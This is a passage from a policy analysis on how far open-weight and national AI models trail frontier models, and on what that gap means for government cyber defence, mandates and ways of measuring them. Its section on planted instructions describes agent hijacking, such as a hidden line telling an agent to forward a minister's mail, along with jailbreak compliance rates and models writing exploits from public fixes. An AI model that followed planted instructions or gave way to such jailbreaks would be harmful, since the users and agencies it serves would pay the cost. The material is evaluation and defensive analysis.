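| Epoch's index of security skills | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| US government tests | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |

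The choice of test probably explains much of the difference. A model may have been trained on a public benchmark's questions, and its maker can choose which results to publish. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, puts the gap at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. CAISI used some private tests. As an American agency, it has some interest in a large gap, but it committed to its list of tests before seeing any results, which left it less room to pick ones that favoured American models.

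CAISI's method also estimates how a gap in ability affects success on a single task. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)). It rescales ability so that every 200 points triple the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a 460-point difference that multiplies the odds by 3^2.3, or about 12.5. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 90% of the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro should solve it about 42% of the time.

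### Converting a score into a delay

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, and the group had earlier estimated that the top score was rising by about 14 points a year. A model that scored 160 would therefore be about a year behind:

(174 − 160) ÷ 14 = 1 year

That is too long, because progress has sped up. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.35, on 23 April 2026, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 exactly 200 days later. The top score rose by almost 15 points in that time, or about 27 points a year. A model that scored 160 in November was therefore less than seven months behind. Epoch's average gap of 8 points, or four months, also implies a fast recent rate of 24 points a year.

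A gap in points is probably a better guide than a gap in months to how much worse a model is. The gap in months shows how long a buyer would have to wait to catch up. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It is also the difference between Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 at 166 in October. Gaps of a few points between individual models may be noise. Epoch scores Kimi K2.6 at 151.6, for example, with a margin of error from 148.4 to 159.3.

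### Models from national programmes

All the models in the table come from American or Chinese companies. Other countries' open-weight models lag by at least as much, because any that beat Kimi K3.1 Pro would itself be the open-weight leader. The real gap is likely to be much larger. India's Sarvam released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in March 2026 (Raschka, 2026, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*). Kimi K3 has about 27 times as many parameters as the larger one. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but Sarvam has no obvious advantage that would make up for such a large difference.

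A small budget does not rule out a decent model. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, roughly an eleventh of its speculative estimate for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150. A country with a few thousand good chips and a skilled team could perhaps build something similar, but few countries have such a team, and Moonshot had years of experience.

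An Indian official told Business Standard in November that some domestic models had achieved up to 80% of the capacity of leading frontier models. The official did not name a model or a test, and the figure could mean very different things:

- **Points on the Epoch index.** Eighty per cent of 174 is about 139. OpenAI's o3-mini had already passed that score in January 2025, so the local model would be at least 21 months behind. The index also has no meaningful zero, which makes percentages of it misleading. By the same arithmetic, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 would have 72% of the capacity of Fable 5.2.
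- **Correct answers on a test.** If the leading model got 95% right, the local one would get 76%. It would make nearly five times as many mistakes.
- **Length of task.** The research group METR measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, counting the hours a human expert would need. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. A local model that handled tasks 80% as long would be less than two months behind.

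The choice of test matters as much as the choice of measure. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5.5 on one mathematics contest and reached 91% of its score on a public programming benchmark, but only 56% on a private programming benchmark and 45% on hacking puzzles. An official could easily pick a flattering number, and "up to" suggests that 80% was the best result. The claim is therefore weak evidence about what a defence ministry would get from a domestic model, especially for security work.

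### Finding and fixing flaws

The clearest loss is in the search for exploitable flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself, and gave it only to selected defenders. The Anthropic study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

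Their head start lasted about four months, until August, when Zhipu released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong skills of the same kind. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of cases but never got past those of the protected Claude models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and benefits from this comparison, but Epoch separately ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for security skills.

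Speed also matters after somebody finds a flaw, because software makers often publish the code of a fix before it reaches users, and an attacker can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, had GLM-5.3 do this for the browser Firefox. Using about $1,000 of computing power, it produced working attacks on six recent releases. A victim only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files and steal saved passwords. Users of South Korea's banking programs, who often had to wait for their bank to offer a new version, would be exposed for much longer than Firefox users.

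A country can benefit from this work without having its own copy of a leading model. When a partner of Anthropic finds a flaw in widely used software, everyone who installs the fix is safer. National products get much less of this help from abroad, and a capable adversary may search them for flaws with a stronger model than the local maker is allowed to use. A mandate for local AI therefore does the most damage in a country that also requires local software.

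In a July 2026 experiment, UK and US government testers gave Kimi K3 and leading American models 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and asked for working exploits. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a large gap: the best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

The testers also let the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours.

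| Model | Average step reached | Completed the whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 11 | – |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 17 | 1 of 10 attempts |
| Leading American models | 28.5 | Up to 7 of 10 attempts |

The simulated network had no defenders, and the testers turned off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do. The test shows the models' capabilities but overstates those a foreign ministry could buy. It is also out of date, since GLM-5.3 came out a month later.

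### Resistance to planted instructions

An AI agent is a model that can use tools, for example to read email, run programs or send files. An attacker can hijack it by hiding instructions in something it will read. A message to a ministry might contain a line telling the agent to forward the minister's correspondence, and a weak agent would do so. NIST, which CAISI belongs to, calls this agent hijacking. Evaluators test for it by giving an agent an ordinary task, planting a malicious instruction in the material it has to read, and counting how often it carries out the instruction.

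In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and stole login details. CAISI also tested jailbreaking, in which the user tries to talk the model out of its safeguards. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The testers ran the weights on local machines, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so a ministry running its own copy could expect similar results unless it added protections.

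A 12-fold difference in hijacking rates matters less against a patient attacker. Suppose a planted email has a 1% chance of hijacking the stronger agent and a 12% chance of hijacking the weaker one, with each attempt independent. For a 90% chance of success, the attacker needs about 18 emails against the weaker agent and about 229 against the stronger. A criminal might give up on the stronger agent, but an intelligence service can send 229 emails over a few months. The ministry still gains something from the stronger agent, because each extra email gives it another chance to notice the attack.

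A later public competition tested more models, 13 in all, from nine American and Chinese companies. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack them, and every model failed at least once, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the research paper about the competition, reports that the organisers hid the models' names and shuffled them for each participant so that nobody could concentrate on a company they disliked. The organisers also turned off most models' step-by-step reasoning to make the comparison fairer, which may have made some models easier or harder to hijack than in normal use.

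In the competition, more capable models were not consistently harder to hijack, so a national developer that trained carefully against these attacks might do well despite a large capability gap. However, attacks that worked on the most resistant models often also worked on less resistant ones, while the reverse was less common. An adversary could therefore develop an attack on a leading model that anyone can rent, then use it against a ministry's model that the adversary has never been able to test.

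Chinese models may be getting harder to hijack. In its evaluation of GLM-5.2, CAISI tried 31 public attacks, picked the best one for each combination of model, malicious task and route (email, calendar entry or document), and then measured it on new examples. This test is harder than using the same attack on every model, and more realistic, because a real attacker would also pick what works. GLM-5.2 was still easier to hijack than the American closed models CAISI tested, but NIST describes it as potentially more resistant than other Chinese open-weight models.

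The published American tests of Moonshot's models did not cover hijacking. CAISI examined the general ability and censorship of Kimi K2 Thinking, and the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 covered only hacking. An earlier model, Kimi K2, was tested in the hijacking competition. The organisers have repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) by the AI company Reflection. Governments that plan to require a local model could enter it in a later round, which would cost little and give them a figure to compare with those of other models.

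### Detection and response

Britain's NCSC reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that the attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or with access to closed models from illegal resellers. The weaknesses they used were not new, but the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, leaving less time for organisations that neglect basic security.

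Three weeks earlier the agency had been less certain. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months, but officials had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws companies were finding (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The Linux project alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. The two statements are compatible, because attackers can use AI to exploit old flaws more often without making much use of the new ones. Organisations may also have become quicker to blame AI for an incident.

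On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC advises organisations to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours.

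Most of that advice does not require a leading model. An organisation can close an unused internet connection with no AI at all. AI helps more with testing whether an urgent fix will break other systems, and with repairing old software that nobody maintains. Results from CAISI's private programming test, in which a model has to rewrite an existing tool in another programming language, suggest that weaker models would do this work noticeably worse. GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44%.

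There is much less direct evidence on detection, because these evaluations measure how well models attack and program, not how well they spot intruders. A weaker model that reads every log entry might catch more intrusions than a stronger one that is too expensive to run on all of them.

A defender facing a criminal who uses a free Chinese model needs a model about as good, but not the best in the world. A rule that allowed only Indian-developed models, like the one Indian officials are considering, could leave a ministry with a weaker model than the ones criminals can download. A capable adversary would probably have something better still. A mandate would therefore do much less harm if it let ministries run foreign open-weight models on their own machines, though the risk of backdoors would remain.

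### Why a weaker model may be good enough

Supporters of mandates can reply that most government work does not need a frontier model. Mozilla concludes that open and closed models are both adequate for tasks that take a human less than eight hours. Mozilla promotes open software, but the claim is plausible for translating letters or searching case files. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automated work. The argument is weaker for security, where an attacker may need only one missed flaw, and it offers little support for national models that are well behind the best open ones.

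The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the leading models, and this gap matters less if a ministry can wait. If the recent pattern continues, an open-weight model will probably match Fable 5.2's abilities sometime in 2027. But a four-month delay was long enough for Mythos Preview's users to find thousands of flaws that others could not, and attackers will also use such delays.

Isolating the model is a stronger reply. Every harmful action in CAISI's DeepSeek test, from sending phishing emails to stealing login details, needed a tool or a network connection. A weak model on a disconnected machine may therefore expose a ministry less than a strong agent that can read outside email and send files. However, a disconnected model cannot check the latest reports of attacks or install a fix across a network. Isolation also works equally well with a foreign open-weight model, so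 it supports controlling the machine more than choosing a local developer.

Stronger models may also be less useful for security than their general scores suggest, because developers remove or block hacking skills. Moonshot took cyberattack material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. TNW reported in October that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. Defenders looking for flaws need many of the same skills as attackers, so these restrictions hinder both. Anthropic's stricter filter on Fable 5 had a similar effect on honest programmers. A government that controlled a domestic developer could order a version for its security agencies that kept these skills, which would be an advantage if the developer could teach them to a model.

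### Where the gap matters most

| Task | Likely effect of the gap | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching national software for unknown flaws | Large | Few outsiders search it, and an adversary may use a stronger model |
| Repairing old systems and testing urgent fixes | Large | Weaker models do much worse on difficult programming |
| Investigating an unfamiliar intrusion | Probably large | The work is long and open-ended, though few tests measure it |
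| Running an agent that reads outside email and can act | Varies | Resistance to hijacking matters more than general ability |
| Sorting routine security alerts | Small | Speed and cost matter more than peak ability |
| Translating, summarising and searching internal files | Small | A mistake rarely gives an attacker a way in |

Relatively few people do the tasks in the top three rows, and they work mostly in cyber agencies, software companies and the security teams of large operators. The bottom two rows cover most of what ordinary civil servants do with AI. A government could therefore require local models for most staff and exempt its security specialists without much harm to either aim. The exemption would help only if the specialists could get the better model, and ENISA's three-month wait for Mythos 5 shows that they may not.

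## Measuring whether a mandate improved security

No government appears to have published figures showing whether a sovereign technology mandate reduced intrusions. A government could measure five outcomes, but each can mislead.

| Outcome | Who collects it | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Successful state intrusions | Cyber agencies and intelligence services | Victims conceal them, and some go unnoticed |
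| How attackers first got in | Incident-response companies | Each company sees only its own customers |
| Time to detection | Incident-response companies | Intrusions that nobody detects don't count |
| Time to patch | Companies that scan networks for flaws | It misses flaws that attackers use before a patch exists |
| Independently discovered flaws | Researchers, software makers and public catalogues | More testing finds more flaws |

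Estonia is more open than most countries about intrusions into state systems. RIA, its state cyber authority, reported in *2025 brought another record number of vulnerabilities* that attackers had compromised Ivanti VPN devices at two state authorities, most likely before fixes existed, but did not say who the attackers were. A government that concealed such cases would look safer than Estonia. Even an honest count can lag by years. Investigators traced Salt Typhoon's campaign back to at least 2021, about three years before the public heard of it.

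**Time to detection.** Mandiant's median detection time depends heavily on who reveals the intrusion. In 2025, according to Kutscher, it was nine days when organisations found the intruder themselves, 25 when an outsider told them, and seven when the attackers announced themselves, usually with a ransom note. More ransomware can therefore shorten the overall median even if detection doesn't improve. Better monitoring can lengthen it, because an agency that finds a three-year-old intrusion will report a longer detection time than one that never looks.

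**Time to patch.** Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that the median time to completely fix a flaw on CISA's list of those attackers are known to have used rose from 32 days to 43 in a year. The median organisation had 16 of these flaws to fix, up from 11, so the delay may partly reflect a heavier workload. Comparing products would require separate figures for how long the maker took to issue a fix and how long the customer took to install it. The list also covers only flaws with a number in the international CVE catalogue, so this measure could miss slow fixes to a product like ViPNet, whose 2026 flaw had only a Russian number.

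**Discovered flaws.** RIA's figures show that reported flaws more than doubled from 6,447 in 2016 to 14,643 in 2017, and reached 48,176 in 2025. The 2017 jump came from people looking harder and recording more of what they found, not from software becoming twice as bad.

Flaw counts are easy to misread. www1.ru's *Data at Risk* reports that the security company AppSec Solutions tested more than 1,200 Russian Android apps in 2025 and found high-severity or critical flaws in 84% of them. It found 48,800 flaws, or about 40 per app, which was 63% more than the year before. The company did not report the same test on foreign apps, so the 84% figure cannot show that Russian apps are worse. Studies of South Korea's banking software have the same gap. The apps also included games and streaming services, which have little to do with critical infrastructure. The rise from the previous year could reflect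 worse code, better testing tools or both.

### How intruders first get in

The largest collections of data on how attackers first gain access come from security companies. Verizon combined cases from almost a hundred contributors, covering more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) uses the company's own investigations. Positive Technologies published figures from more than 100 projects, mostly in former Soviet countries, so its data come closest to describing organisations under Russia's mandate.

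| Source | Exploited flaws | Stolen or poorly protected logins |
|---|---|---|
| Kutscher (Mandiant) | 32% | 9% |
| Verizon | 31% | 13% |
| Rapid7 | 24.6% | 43.9% |
| Positive Technologies | 36%, web applications only | No comparable figure |

Rapid7's result differs partly because it has different customers and partly because it counts different things. Its 43.9% covers incidents in which a login lacked proper multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone). Mandiant puts logins stolen by voice phishing in a separate category.

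Definitions also change over time. The share Verizon reports for credential abuse fell from 22% to 13% in a year, but it would have been 16% if Verizon had not started counting pretexting separately. (Pretexting means deceiving someone with an invented story, often by phone.) When Verizon counts credential abuse at any stage of a breach, the share is 39%.

The figures for suppliers vary even more. Attackers first got in through a third-party compromise in 5% of Mandiant's cases, while Positive Technologies traced 28% of its own to contractors. Verizon found some third-party involvement, a much broader category, in 48% of breaches. These cases mostly involve attackers breaking into a supplier or abusing its access, so none of the three figures estimates how often a supplier turns against its customers.

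These percentages are shares of known breaches, and Verizon warns readers not to treat them as an organisation's chance of a breach. Suppose that 100 agencies suffer ten breaches in a year, three of them through flaws. If better training then prevents four of the other seven, the share that began with flaws rises from 30% to 50%, although the chance of a breach through a flaw has not changed. To estimate the chance of a breach, researchers also need to know how many organisations had none.

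Most of the data also describe attacks by criminals. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) attributes 21% of breaches in education and 15% in manufacturing to espionage, but only 3% in finance and 2% in healthcare. Differences in reporting rules may explain some of the variation. Positive Technologies found traces of known advanced groups at 43% of the organisations it worked with, but organisations that call in investigators are more likely than others to have been attacked.

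The headline figures support a high starting estimate for the risk from flaws, but they cannot be used to compare a local product with the one it replaces because they do not separate domestic from foreign products.

### What data-localisation research adds

The closest systematic work on how sovereignty rules affect defence is about data. In *The Risks to Cybersecurity from Data Localization*, Swire and Kennedy-Mayo (2025) examined "hard" localisation, which prohibits sending certain data abroad. They assessed how a ban on personal data leaving a country would affect each of the 14 groups of controls in ISO 27002, an international standard for managing information security. They concluded that it would weaken every group except physical security.

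The main problem is that defenders would be unable to see part of their own network. EU law treats many internet addresses and device identifiers as personal data, so a company with offices in Europe and a security team in America might not be allowed to send the team its European login records. It could move the team to Europe, but if India had the same rule, no single team could see the whole network. An intruder would have no reason to obey the localisation rule and could move freely between the offices.

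Swire and Kennedy-Mayo also expect customers to lose access to foreign security services, whose best specialists may work in only one or two countries, and to receive less information about attacks on others. *Risks to cybersecurity from data localization, organized by techniques, tactics and procedures* (Swire, Kennedy-Mayo and colleagues, 2024) applies the same approach to the methods of attackers and defenders.

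A country that keeps every backup at home could lose them all in a war or an earthquake. Ukraine relaxed its restrictions on storing government data in public clouds about a week before Russia invaded in February 2022.

This research gives a good list of ways a rule could do harm, but it does not measure how much harm follows. The count of 13 gives equal weight to a manager who cannot see which foreign employees finished their training and a security team that cannot trace an intruder. The 2025 paper also leaves government surveillance out of its main analysis, although reducing foreign surveillance is one of the main reasons for such rules. Microsoft, which sells cloud services across borders, helped fund the work.

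The findings apply only partly to sovereign technology mandates. A ministry with all its staff in one country loses little from a ban on sending its logs abroad, and a mandate for local software may not restrict data. The loss of foreign security services is more relevant because a strict mandate could exclude them directly. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo accept that the effect may be smaller in China, which has a large domestic market and buys few foreign security services. They also suggest exceptions, such as letting a foreign expert see the data when local staff cannot solve a problem.

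Researchers could test some of these predictions. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo cite a count of 144 localisation restrictions in at least 62 countries by 2021, about twice as many as in 2017. If these restrictions harm defence as much as Swire and Kennedy-Mayo expect, companies should take longer to detect intruders in countries that adopted them than in similar countries that did not.

### An illustrative break-even calculation

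A simple model shows how much worse a local product can be before a mandate does more harm than good. All the percentages here are illustrative. The model has two independent routes of harm, a hostile supplier and an exploitable flaw:

| Yearly chance of harm | Foreign product | Local product |
|---|---|---|
| From a hostile supplier | 1% | 0.2% |
| From a flaw | 10% | 13% |
| From at least one of them | 10.9% | 13.2% |

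The total is slightly less than the sum because both kinds of harm can happen in the same year. For the foreign product, the chance of avoiding both is 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891, so the chance of at least one is 10.9%. The local supplier's risk is not zero because a local company can have a hidden foreign owner, as Crypto AG did.

With these numbers, the mandate makes the country less secure, even though it cuts the risk from hostile suppliers by four-fifths. To break even, the local product's flaw risk *x* would have to satisfy:

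0.998 × (1 − *x*) = 0.891, so *x* ≈ 10.7%

A perfectly loyal local supplier would raise the limit only to 10.9%. When the risk from hostile suppliers is small, removing it can offset only a small increase in the risk from flaws.

The result also depends on how hostile the foreign supplier is. If the local product's flaw risk stays at 13%, the mandate improves security once the yearly chance of harm from the foreign supplier exceeds about 3.5%. A government might reasonably believe the chance is higher if it buys network equipment from its main rival, but probably would not if it buys office software from an ally.

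The model leaves out supply cutoffs. If a cutoff did as much harm as an intrusion and could affect only the foreign product, the mandate would be the better choice under the original numbers when the yearly chance of a cutoff exceeded about 2.6%.

Treating the attack routes as independent probably makes the mandate look better than it is. A foreign government that loses access through a supplier may start looking for flaws in the local replacement, which would make an attack through those flaws more likely.

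### When one kind of harm costs more

So far the model has treated all harm as equal. Suppose instead that an attack through a flaw causes 1 unit of harm and a hostile supplier causes *r* units. The expected yearly harm is then 0.10 + 0.01*r* for the foreign product and 0.13 + 0.002*r* for the local one.

| Cost of a hostile supplier (*r*) | Expected loss, foreign | Expected loss, local |
|---|---|---|
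| 1 | 0.110 | 0.132 |
| 3.75 | 0.1375 | 0.1375 |
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.150 |
| 50 | 0.600 | 0.230 |

The mandate improves security if a hostile supplier does more than 3.75 times as much harm as an attack through a flaw. That is plausible for encryption and network equipment, because a supplier's access can last a long time. Crypto AG's customers, for example, were exposed for decades. If harm grows in proportion to time, and an attack through a flaw lasts 122 days, Mandiant's median for espionage, a hostile supplier would do 3.75 times as much harm after about 15 months of access.

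Concentration weakens the case for a mandate, because a single flaw in a required product can expose every ministry. If an attack through a flaw in the local product does 1.5 units of harm instead of 1, the hostile supplier would have to do about 12 times as much harm as an attack on the foreign product for the mandate to improve security.

The model therefore supports mandates for a few sensitive products over mandates for everything. It can't show which products a mandate should cover, because nobody has good estimates of the percentages.

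### A study that could settle more of the question

Waiting for real breaches would take too long. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a yearly breach risk of 10.9% from one of 13.2% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need to observe about 3,200 agencies on each product for a year. With 100 agencies on each, the study would take 32 years, even if investigators noticed every breach.

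Red teams, hired testers who attack an organisation with its permission, can produce results much sooner because every test is a serious attempt to get in. Verizon lists red-team findings among the strongest evidence an organisation can have about its own defences. If testers got into 50% of agencies using one product and 70% of those using the other, about 90 tests per product would usually be enough to detect the difference.

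A government that had already decided on a mandate could use its introduction as an experiment:

1. It draws lots to divide 90 similar agencies into three groups of 30.
2. The same red team tests all 90 on the foreign product, with a fixed budget and time limit.
3. One group switches to the local product each year, and the team tests all 90 agencies again after each switch.
4. The researchers record whether the team got in, how it did so, how long the agency took to notice and how long the maker took to fix the flaws.
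5. An independent body publishes the results for both products once the makers have had time to issue fixes.

This would produce 180 tests of each product, although repeated tests of one agency provide less information than tests of separate agencies. Agencies that have not yet switched show what would have happened without the switch, which matters when attacks are changing as fast as they did in late 2026. Choosing the order by lot prevents the government from switching its best-run agencies first. Testing the early groups again in later years would show whether any new weaknesses were temporary.

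Russia's staggered deadlines will not allow such a clean comparison, because the least important facilities get the most time by default. A difference in security between early and late adopters could come mostly from the facilities rather than the software.

The red team would need equal practice with both products, since testers who know one better will find more ways into it. Researchers could also give separate testers a copy of each product and equal time to look for flaws, which would provide the comparison missing from the Russian app study. The government would have to commit to publishing the results and to a list of measures before the first test, because it would have a reason to withhold results that made its policy look bad.

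The study could not measure how often suppliers turn hostile. Testers could imitate a hostile supplier by sending a harmless but unauthorised update, but this would test only whether anybody noticed. Unlike a red team, which works for weeks and follows rules, an intelligence service can wait for years and bribe an employee. The results would be better evidence about the difference between two products than about the absolute risk of either.

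### Testing an AI mandate

An AI mandate would be much easier to test, because an agency can run several models side by side on copies of the same system with invented data. At least three are worth comparing: the local model the mandate allows, the best foreign open-weight model running on the agency's own machines, and a leading closed model accessed over the internet. Comparing the first two would show what the government gives up by insisting on a local developer. If the agency compared the local model only with the closed one, it could not tell whether a difference came from the model or from where it ran.

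The researchers could run three main tests:

- **Hijacking.** Testers try to hijack an agent built on each model, choosing the best attack for each, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.
- **Defence.** Security staff use each model to search software that contains known flaws and to repair what they find. Researchers count the flaws found, the time taken and the faulty repairs. This measures the capability gap where it matters, which a general benchmark does not.
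- **Code.** Programmers use each model for ordinary work, and reviewers who do not know which model they used look for exploitable flaws in the result.

AI tests can be repeated enough times to detect small differences. The hijacking competition collected roughly 19,000 attempts per model. If two models had hijacking rates of 10.9% and 13.2%, about 3,200 independent attempts on each would usually reveal the difference. Researchers would need more than that because many attempts come from the same people using similar tricks.

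Backdoors would remain the hardest part to measure, because testers are unlikely to find a well-chosen trigger. The break-even calculation can still help. If the tests implied flaw risks like the illustrative ones, 10% for the foreign model and 13% for the local one, officials would only have to judge whether the chance of harm from a backdoor was above about 3.5% a year, or above a lower threshold if they thought a backdoor would do more harm than an ordinary flaw.

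India could start testing now, before its officials decide on a rule. It would have to publish the results quickly and repeat the tests after each major model release, because a comparison can be out of date within months.
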